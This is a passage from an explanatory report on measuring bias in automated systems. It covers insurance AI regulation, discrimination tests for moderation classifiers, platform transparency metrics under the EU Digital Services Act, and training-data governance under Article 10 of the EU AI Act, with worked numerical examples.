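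These steps resemble the three steps of a Title VII claim, but the insurer has to carry out all of them itself, including the search for an alternative. That is sensible because only the insurer can retrain its model. The circular suggests measures such as impact ratios and z-tests but doesn't set a passing threshold. Debevoise notes that insurers must also tell customers what information led to an unfavourable decision and where it came from, which gives people a chance to correct mistakes.

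### The NAIC pilot

Other states have mostly worked through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 88% of the car insurers in its survey used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, as did 92% of health insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. Car and home insurers had mostly built their pricing and underwriting models themselves. In 2023 NAIC adopted a model bulletin reminding insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law, including the ban on unfair discrimination.

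In March 2026, twelve states began piloting a common questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. They were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately.

The four-part draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) covers how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, the details of its high-risk models and the data they use. Insurers must explain how they test high-risk models for problems including unfair discrimination. They must also disclose whether a model uses race, education, job history, ZIP codes or other listed data.

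Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the project. In comments on an early draft that NAIC published, one respondent suggested that a privacy working group might be a better place for the questions about data.

The pilot led to several changes. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists new requests for an inventory of models and an account of how the insurer oversees vendors' models. Insurers must also separately count generalized linear models, which are conventional statistical formulas. Regulators were right not to exempt these models, because they can use a proxy as easily as a neural network can.

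NAIC also renamed the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the old name had caused confusion, since the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

Regulators planned to consider a final version at NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November. Each state could choose whether to use the final version. The August draft contains no standard test, no maximum gap and no request for premiums or claims by race. An insurer that had never tested for a disparity could answer every question without anyone learning whether a disparity existed.

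California, one of the pilot states, is also gathering its own evidence. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state's regulator is surveying insurers, with answers due by 30 December, and has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December on fairness and other safeguards. The regulator will use the results to decide whether it needs further rules.

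### Measured price gaps

Most published studies compare neighbourhoods, because outsiders can't see individual customers' claims. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance quotes with average liability payouts by ZIP code in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. All the quotes were for a 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record. Some insurers charged as much as 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar payouts.

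Insurers replied that the payouts were averages for the whole market and did not show what any one company's customers cost. This is a valid criticism, especially where an insurer has few customers in an area. The industry also said, correctly, that it doesn't collect or use customers' race, but that doesn't rebut a claim about proxies.

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice examined the car insurance costs of about 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. In 2022 it reported that people of colour paid on average £250 a year more than white people. It also collected quotes for different postcodes and found that prices were at least £280 higher where people of colour made up more than half the population. Crime, road accidents and deprivation did not explain the gap.

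The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices and that premiums reflect many other risks. Citizens Advice studied people in debt, who are not typical customers, and didn't have insurers' claims records. Its figures are a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of overcharging.

The North Carolina study by Xin, Hooker and Huang found higher premiums for Black voters, but it has a similar limit because it did not compare premiums with claims.

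Matched-pair tests give clearer evidence when an insurer uses a characteristic directly. In a 2021 study, researchers led by Alessandro Fabris collected Italian car insurance quotes for otherwise identical drivers and found that birthplace and sex both changed the price directly, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Where the drivers live can't explain this difference, because their addresses were the same. The researchers also found that riskier drivers saw fewer quotes on a comparison website, a disadvantage that a study of prices alone would miss.

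The best evidence for the insurers comes from a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of credit-based insurance scores, which used policy and claims data from several large car insurers. The scores predicted claims, and using them raised the average predicted cost of Black customers by about 10%. When the agency controlled for race, ethnicity and income in estimating the scores' effect, the increase was still about 9%, so only about a tenth of it came from the scores acting as a proxy. This is close to a real-world version of the smoking example, with a much smaller proxy effect. However, the data are more than 20 years old, and modern models use many more inputs. The study also does not settle whether people with poor credit should pay more for car insurance at all.

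Regulators can get better data than charities or journalists. The District of Columbia's insurance department hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to examine unintentional bias in car insurance. The project was designed to use insurers' records and infer race with BIFSG. With such records, an auditor can link each customer's premium to that customer's claims, which neither ProPublica nor Citizens Advice could do.

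### Running a test on an insurer's own records

An insurer should start with matched quotes because they are cheap and need no customer data. The tester requests prices for customers who are identical except for name, birthplace or sex, and any difference needs an immediate explanation. The tester should also record refusals and missing quotes. As with hiring software, passing this test doesn't rule out proxies.

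Next, the tester compares the groups' loss ratios. A group's loss ratio is its total claims divided by its total premiums. With the unaware prices in the smoking example, the ratio is 120/144, or 0.83, for group A and 270/246, or 1.10, for group B. Group A's lower ratio suggests that it is overpaying. If group B had the higher premiums and also the lower loss ratio, its claims would not fully justify its higher premiums. The actuarial defence would then fail, and both sides should agree that the insurer has a problem.

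The comparison requires many customers because most people make no claim in a given year. Suppose 5% of customers claim each year and every claim costs $5,000, for an average of $250 per customer. The tester would need about 30,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average cost. Real claims vary in size, so the number needed is higher. A small insurer may have to combine several years of data.

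Claims records can also contain label bias. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit filed in 2022, Black homeowners allege that the insurer subjected their claims to more scrutiny and delay than those of white homeowners. If an insurer wrongly pays one group less, that group's recorded costs will be lower than its true losses, and its premiums will look less justified than they are. If dishonest repair shops in a group's area inflate its claims, this has the opposite effect. The tester should compare how often the insurer investigates, reduces and rejects each group's claims before trusting the loss ratios.

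To look for proxies, the tester then fits the cost model to claims with and without group membership and checks which inputs lose predictive power when it is included. Calculating discrimination-free prices shows how much the proxies change what customers pay. If a model's unaware price for some customers is $45 a year above the discrimination-free price, the insurer can identify the inputs causing the difference and try replacing them with more direct measures of risk. A car insurer might replace occupation with mileage or braking, after testing the new inputs in the same way.

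All of these tests should use the price the customer pays. Some insurers start from expected cost and then charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, a practice called price optimisation. Since 2022 British regulators have banned insurers from charging renewing home and car customers more than equivalent new ones. Where such adjustments remain legal, a tester who examines only the cost model may find it fair even though one group pays more for reasons unrelated to its claims.

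## Testing content moderation

Moderation software can fail a group of users by removing too many of their harmless posts or by leaving up too much of the abuse aimed at them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures over-moderation and under-moderation. Testers can detect over-moderation by comparing false positive rates across groups of authors, and under-moderation by comparing false negative rates for abuse aimed at different groups.

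### Why the four-fifths rule misleads

Suppose two groups each write a million harmless posts, and a platform removes 2% of group A's and 4% of group B's. Group A keeps 98% of its posts and group B keeps 96%, a ratio of 0.98, which passes the four-fifths rule. But group B loses 40,000 harmless posts, twice as many as group A. The platform would fail the rule only if it removed more than 21.6% of group B's harmless posts, over ten times group A's rate. A tester should compare the error rates and report both their ratio (here 2) and their difference (2 percentage points).

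Overall accuracy is also misleading, because abuse is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful. Software that never removed anything would have handled more than 99.7% of those tweets correctly.

Because hateful posts are rare, even a low false positive rate can also produce a lot of mistakes. If software catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then out of 100,000 posts with the same share of hate, it would flag 261 hateful posts and 997 harmless ones. About four in five flags would be wrong. Many research datasets are half hateful and half harmless, and on one of those, about 99% of the same software's flags would be correct.

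### Comparing dialects and languages

The best-known evidence of over-moderation comes from two 2019 papers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that the workers had considered inoffensive, the classifier wrongly called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of White users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that classifiers trained on five sets of tweets tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates.

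Platforms rarely know their users' race, so Sap and colleagues inferred the dialect of each tweet from its words. But many Black Americans don't write in African American English, or do so only sometimes. In a large collection of tweets sorted by dialect, the classifier was about twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as tweets in White-aligned English. In another collection, where users had stated their own race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label Black users' tweets offensive as White users' tweets. A dialect test may therefore overstate the average gap between Black and White users, while accurately describing how the classifier treats people who write in the dialect.

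A bigger problem is that the 46.3% figure depends on the crowdworkers' labels being correct. In a separate experiment, workers who were told a tweet's likely dialect thought 33.1% of African American English tweets could offend someone, compared with 42.5% among workers who weren't told. If the original workers also misread the dialect, some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes too.

The same comparison works for languages, but only with enough harmless posts in each language. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier that screens TikTok videos for child safety and ran it on 790 clips, mostly in Vietnamese or English. The classifier wrongly flagged two of the 12 harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify, and four of the 46 harmless English ones. The gap of eight percentage points is far from statistically significant.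 If the true rates were that far apart, a tester would need roughly 270 harmless clips in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers found clearer evidence earlier in the process. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's speech and on-screen text, and this limit cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones. A test at this stage has much more data because it can use every clip, while a test for false positives can use only the harmless ones. This result doesn't show that the limit caused wrongful removals, but it gives the developer a specific problem to fix.

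### Swapping identity terms

Software can also rate a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions of a Google classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

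To measure this, they wrote sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", and filled them with many different identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The researchers calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up how far the terms were from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|

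They did the same for false negatives. The total grows with the number of terms, so a tester can use it to compare two models on the same list but not on lists of different lengths. The total also doesn't show which terms contribute most to it, so the tester should publish the rate for each term as well.

Test sentences built from templates are easy to produce, and the correct label is usually obvious. But they only test how software treats posts about a group, not posts by its members. Software could classify "I am a Black person" correctly and still flag everyday African American English. Real posts are also longer and messier than templates, and a developer who knows the templates can train a model to pass the test.

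### Comparing scores with AUC

Much moderation software gives each post a score, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it acts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that don't depend on this choice. They use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the software ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers calculate it for three sets of posts:

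- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless posts that all mention the group. A low value means that the software can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmful posts that don't mention the group with harmless posts that do. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless posts that don't mention the group with harmful posts that do. A low value warns of false negatives.

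Suppose a model gives eight posts these scores:

| | Harmless posts | Harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Don't mention it | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 |

The subgroup AUC is 1, because both harmful posts that mention the group score higher than both harmless ones, so a tester who looked only at posts about the group would have found no problem. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is only 0.75, because the harmless post about the group that scored 0.65 ranks above the harmful post that scored 0.60. With a threshold of 0.60 the platform wrongly removes that harmless post, and with 0.70 it misses some abuse.

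These measures can still miss a disparity. If the group's harmless posts had scored 0.30 and 0.50, all three AUCs would be 1, but a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.40 would wrongly remove one of them and no other harmless post. Borkan and colleagues add another measure, the average equality gap, to detect such shifts in scores. A platform should also calculate error rates at the threshold it uses. AUC is not useful for a language model that outputs only "remove" or "keep".

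### Functional tests and what they miss

A functional test checks one skill at a time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 such tests for *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing civil society groups. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a model should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". Other tests use counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. A model that fails only those tests has a specific weakness that an overall accuracy score would hide.

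*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety tests contain no posts that mix two languages, although people in multilingual societies routinely write that way.

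Functional tests deliberately use clear-cut cases, so passing them is only weak evidence of how a model handles disputed posts. They also can't measure how many users a weakness affects. Because anyone can download the cases, a newer model may have been trained on them.

The choice of test data can make the same moderation tool look far too lenient or far too strict. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million requests to five commercial moderation services in 2024. One was Perspective API, a free Google tool that many news sites and researchers used and that Google is now retiring. On a dataset of mostly computer-written, indirect hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On short, explicit posts by real people, it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 42%.

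Google's separate text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless. In a collection of real posts, most of the services often missed hate speech against disabled people. Language models may have a similar weakness. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four models recognised words related to autism but often missed that a sentence was insulting to autistic people.

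### When annotators are the yardstick

Most of these tests need someone to decide which posts are harmful. Asking members of the group concerned can avoid outsiders' mistakes, but group members often disagree too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about 300 posts containing slurs against their own groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for a slur against women. Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people in AI, so these figures don't describe whole communities. They are still a reason not to treat a handful of group members as the final authority.

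In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on the same posts. The models' agreement with the annotators' majority view ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the models' instructions.

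Some of this poor agreement must come from the annotators' own disagreement, since no model can reliably match a majority that might change with one more vote. That disagreement can't explain why WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. But its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so the result is better evidence of the risk of platforms reusing it than of how social networks treat Black users. All eight models are also well behind the current ones.

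Rewriting a model's instructions can produce a misleading improvement. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its results improved more than any other model's. However, it had lowered its scores for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had become more lenient without getting much better at telling them apart. A tester who measured only false positives would have missed the harm to the people being insulted.

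A model might recognise reclaimed slurs better if it had information about the speaker. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that uses a user's profile and tweet to infer whether they are likely to be LGBTQ+, then uses that inference to recognise reclaimed slurs. It did about as well as an ordinary classifier, so the result gives little reason to infer users' sexual orientation.

A safer approach is to keep every annotator's answer and report error rates separately for posts on which nearly all annotators agreed and for the rest. If, among posts that every annotator considered harmless, a platform removes 10% of one group's and 2% of another's, disagreement between annotators can't explain the gap. Collecting posts that are clearly harmless can also help. *SLAyiNG* (2025) assembled harmless examples of queer slang, and two classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of them as toxic.

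### Checking live decisions

A platform can test its whole system, including the human reviewers, by having new reviewers judge a sample of its past decisions. The sample has to include both posts it removed and posts it left up. Suppose the platform removed 20,000 of a million posts in one language. The new reviewers read 500 of the removed posts and find that 100 broke no rules, which suggests about 4,000 wrongful removals. They read 1,000 of the posts left up and find that five broke the rules, which suggests the platform missed about 4,900 violations.

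About 16,000 of the 20,000 removals were correct, which gives an estimated precision of 80%. The system caught those 16,000 out of roughly 20,900 harmful posts, so its recall, or true positive rate, was about 77%. It also removed about 4,000 of roughly 979,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.4%.

The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on five posts. Sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 91%. Reading thousands more random posts would help, but it is more efficient to sample heavily from posts the software scored as suspicious and then weight the results to match the whole platform. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Some of the sample must still come from lower-scoring posts to cover the other half.

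Reviewers shouldn't know what the platform originally decided, and they need to understand the dialect of the posts. BSR, a consultancy Meta hired to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas, reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect. It also had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it left up more prohibited content in Hebrew. In one case, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a block list, confusing one of Islam's holiest mosques with an armed group of a similar name.

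Unlike outsiders, BSR had internal data and interviews, but it couldn't say how large the gap should have been because nobody knew how much prohibited content each side had posted. Meta also had no measure of the content it missed. It didn't record which groups hate speech attacked, so it couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased.

In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It declined to track how common attacks on particular groups are, citing limited resources. This was a poor choice, because Meta can't compare how well it protects different groups unless it knows whom the abuse targets.

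### Auditing from outside

An outside tester can post matched messages from test accounts and see which messages the platform removes. This tests the real system, but fake accounts usually break a platform's rules, and new accounts may get stricter treatment than established ones. It is also a bad way to study under-moderation, because the tester would have to publish abuse that real people might read. Sending text directly to a moderation service, as Hartmann and colleagues did, avoids these problems but does not test the platform's own thresholds and reviewers.

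With enough data, an outsider can instead track what happens to real posts. Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. Five months after they were posted, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that threatened or encouraged violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets.

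Users probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, so Twitter's own removal rate may have been even lower than 20%. The researchers found no clear difference between languages in how much hate Twitter removed, but they could have detected only a large difference. Equal false negative rates would still be a poor result if the platform missed most of the abuse in every language.

The researchers also tested whether software could have done better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging many harmless ones, and the models tested did particularly badly in non-European languages. They then simulated software that ranked tweets for human moderators to check. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German, but a similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many. A platform that uses the same software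 and the same number of moderators for every language could therefore protect some groups much better than others.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish some of these measurements. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Under Article 15, a platform that moderates automatically must report indicators of its software's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation specifies that the indicators are accuracy, precision and recall, and requires platforms to explain how they calculated them.

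The first reports in the standard format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight of them:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | All 24 official languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | All 24 official languages |
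| X | 99% | 100% | 99% | Seven languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | The study gives conflicting accounts |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Accuracy again means little when violations are rare. Facebook's rounds to 100% even though its software caught only about half of the prohibited content. Either YouTube's software caught almost nothing or YouTube defined recall differently from everyone else. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) criticized many platforms for not clearly explaining their methods in earlier reports, and some figures are still hard to believe. For example, X reported to the EU's public database that almost none of its decisions were automated, although it made them nearly instantly.

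Even good precision figures for each language can mislead, because precision depends on how common violations are. It can differ between languages that have the same error rates. With the error rates from the live-decision example, precision is about 80% if 2% of posts break the rules but only about 49% if 0.5% do. A tester should ask for the false positive rate, which the standard indicators don't include.

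The indicators also don't cover dialect, race, religion or disability, or whom the abuse targets. Two other duties in the DSA could supply some of this information. Very large platforms must assess every year whether their services create serious risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The DSA doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum gap between groups, so a platform can discuss the risk without measuring it. The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data to study such risks. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial barriers to this access. It is still the most promising route to an audit like the one of Twitter, but with the removal decisions and scores included.

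### The dispute over political viewpoint

In the United States, the most prominent complaint about moderation is that platforms silence conservatives. Most of the discrimination laws in this area don't protect political viewpoint, so a higher removal rate for one party's supporters is not disparate impact under them. Texas passed a law in 2021 that forbids large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenge to that law back to a lower court but indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed. Federal law also shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. In the EU, by contrast, platforms must consider the Charter of Fundamental Rights in their DSA risk assessments, and the Charter lists political opinion among the forbidden grounds of discrimination.

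Testing for political bias raises the same measurement problem as testing for bias against any other group. Suppose a platform suspends 4% of its conservative users and 2% of its liberal ones. The platform may be biased, or the conservatives may have broken a neutral rule twice as often. Suspension rates alone can't show which is true, and conservatives and liberals may also disagree about whether the rule is neutral.

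A fairer test would have a politically mixed panel judge posts without seeing who wrote them or what the platform did, and compare the error rates for each side. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, similarly requires a note to have support from people with different political views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) warns that small languages may have too few raters for this to work, and a mixed panel would have the same problem. A tester can also swap "Republicans" and "Democrats" in otherwise identical posts, as with identity terms.

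## Governing the training data

A test can show that a system treats groups unequally without showing why. The reason is often in the training data, where a company can find many problems before it trains or buys a model.

### How data makes a model prejudicial

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of a model that learned bias from a company's own records. Reuters reported the story, which Arab News republished as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). From 2014 Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which rated applicants from one to five stars. It trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs neutrally. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and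 graduates of two women's colleges.

The male majority among past applicants, which Fortune (2018) blamed, doesn't fully explain the tool's bias. If 800 men and 200 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each, sex would not have helped a model predict who got hired. The tool could have learned to prefer men if managers had hired them at a higher rate, or if it scored applicants by their resemblance to past ones. Reuters didn't report which outcome the models predicted, or any scores by sex, so neither the cause nor the size of the bias is known. Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, according to The Week's *Amazon axes ‘sexist’ AI recruiting tool*.

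The case also shows why proxies are hard to remove. Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the models had learned to recognise about 50,000 terms and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people.

Training data can also be accurate but measure the wrong outcome. To choose patients for extra care, American health systems used a commercial program that ranked them by predicted medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because less money had been spent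 on treating their illnesses. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 26% more chronic conditions. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 18% to 47%. The right outcome to predict depends on the model's purpose, and an insurer setting premiums does need to predict costs.

A model trained on human-labeled data also learns the labelers' mistakes. In a study by Sap and colleagues, crowdworkers labeled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when they were told the tweets' likely dialect. A classifier trained on labels made without that information would learn to mistake some inoffensive tweets in that dialect for offensive ones.

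Too little training data from a group causes errors even when every label is correct. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested transcription software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. On average, the software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained the software on too few recordings of Black speakers, but could not inspect the training data. An employer that scores interview transcripts could inherit this problem from its transcription vendor.

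### Checks before training

The first check is to record where each data set came from, who made the decisions in it and why the organisation collected it. A data set with a column called "score" that nobody can explain would be a bad result. The purpose matters because a manager who writes appraisals to divide up a bonus may be ranking people within one team, which is a poor guide to how well they would do elsewhere. The Colorado Division of Insurance requires insurers to state the purpose of each external data source, track its versions and explain any material change.

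The next step is to question the label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues' method of comparing people with the same label on an independent measure works here too. For example, if women whose managers rated them three out of five sell 15% more than men with the same rating, the ratings probably understate women's work. The independent measure can also be biased. If managers give men the best sales territories, sales figures will make the women look weaker than they are.

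To check coverage, the tester should count the records for each combination of group and outcome. An employer may have 400 past applicants from group B but have hired only nine, which leaves the model very few examples of success in that group. The tester can also train the model on half of the group's records and then on all of them. If the group's error rate is much lower with all the records, the employer should collect more of them. If the rate is high and barely changes, more of the same data probably won't help, and the employer should look for better inputs or labels.

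The tester can then look for proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the inputs. The AUC is again a useful measure, and here it is the chance that the second model scores a random member of B above a random member of A. If the inputs contain no information about group, the AUC will be about 0.5, and no hiring model that uses only those inputs can systematically favour either group. An AUC of 0.9 means the inputs predict group well, but it doesn't prove harm, since the hiring model may not use the most predictive ones. The worst result is an input that predicts group and strongly affects the hiring score but has no clear connection to the job.

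If people labelled the data, at least two of them should judge the same sample. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 posts as abusive. They would agree on 68% of posts by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 86%, kappa is 0.18/0.32, or 0.56. If they agree on only 74% of posts in another dialect, with the same share marked as abusive, kappa falls to 0.19, which is poor even though 74% sounds respectable. Some annotators also need to know the dialect well, because annotators who all misread it will still agree with each other.

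The organisation should put these findings in a datasheet, a document that stays with the data set. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing it from the electronics industry, where components come with a description of their characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet explains why the data set was created, what it contains, how the data was collected and labelled, which uses are unsuitable and who maintains it. Almost every data set has gaps, so a blank section on known gaps is a worse sign than a long one. A datasheet that describes an older version of the data is also a bad sign.

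Finally, the organisation should decide how long to keep the data and who must approve its use. Old records can make a model less accurate because jobs and managers change, but an employer that deletes them too early may be unable to explain a decision in court. California requires employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for at least four years. Someone other than the developer who wants to use the data should be willing to approve it. Colorado's insurance regulation is a good model for this approval. It requires an officer of the insurer to attest that the insurer complies, and an insurer that can't do so must submit a plan to correct the problem.

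### Reweighing past decisions

If past decisions favoured one group, a developer can give some records more influence than others during training. Kamiran and Calders describe a simple version called reweighing in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). Each record gets this weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have both.

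Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 180 of the 600 in group A and 92 of the 400 in group B, or 27.2% overall. A hired member of B gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.272 / 0.092, or 1.18, and a hired member of A gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.272 / 0.18, or 0.91.

| Past decision | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 180 | 0.91 | 163.2 |
| Group A, rejected | 420 | 1.04 | 436.8 |
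| Group B, hired | 92 | 1.18 | 108.8 |
| Group B, rejected | 308 | 0.95 | 291.2 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a hiring rate of 27.2%. Weighting works well for an input that reveals only an applicant's group. If the word "women's" appeared on every résumé from group B and on none from group A, a model trained on the original data would learn that the word lowers the chance of being hired from 30% to 23%. A model trained on the weighted data would learn no such difference.

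Reweighing does much less to correct for a proxy that also predicted hiring within each group. Suppose managers hired 40% of applicants who lived nearby and 20% of those who lived far away, regardless of group. If half of group A but only 15% of group B lived nearby, this produces the same 180 and 92 hires. A model trained on the weighted data with distance as its only input will predict a 38% chance of hiring for people who live nearby and 21% for the rest. Its average prediction is 29.6% for group A and 23.6% for group B, so the gap shrinks from seven points to six. Worse, the ranking hasn't changed, so an employer that interviews only people who live nearby will still interview half of group A and 15% of group B.

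The method also can't correct individual labels. If a prejudiced manager turned down a capable member of group B, that person still counts as a rejection, with a weight of 0.95. Reweighing doesn't add information about a small group either, since nine hires with a higher weight are still only nine people. If the original gap reflected real differences in how well people would do the job, reweighing will make the model's predictions less accurate. A developer should question the labels before reweighing and test the finished model's selection rates afterwards.

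### Article 10 of the EU AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

Article 10 legally requires much of this from vendors of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and life insurance pricing models. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 covers the data used to train a model, the validation data used to tune it and the testing data used to check the result. All three must meet the standards in the paragraphs that follow. Paragraph 2 requires suitable "data governance and management practices" and lists eight subjects. The examples in the right-hand column show what a vendor of a résumé screener might record:

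| Point | Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why the model predicts job performance rather than past hiring |
| (b) | Collection and origin, including the original purpose of personal data | Which employers supplied the résumés, and why they had collected them |
| (c) | Preparation, such as annotation, labelling and cleaning | Instructions to annotators and their kappa scores |
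| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Evidence that appraisals reflect good work |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Records counted by group and outcome |
| (f) | Examination for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or cause unlawful discrimination | Tests for proxies and label bias |
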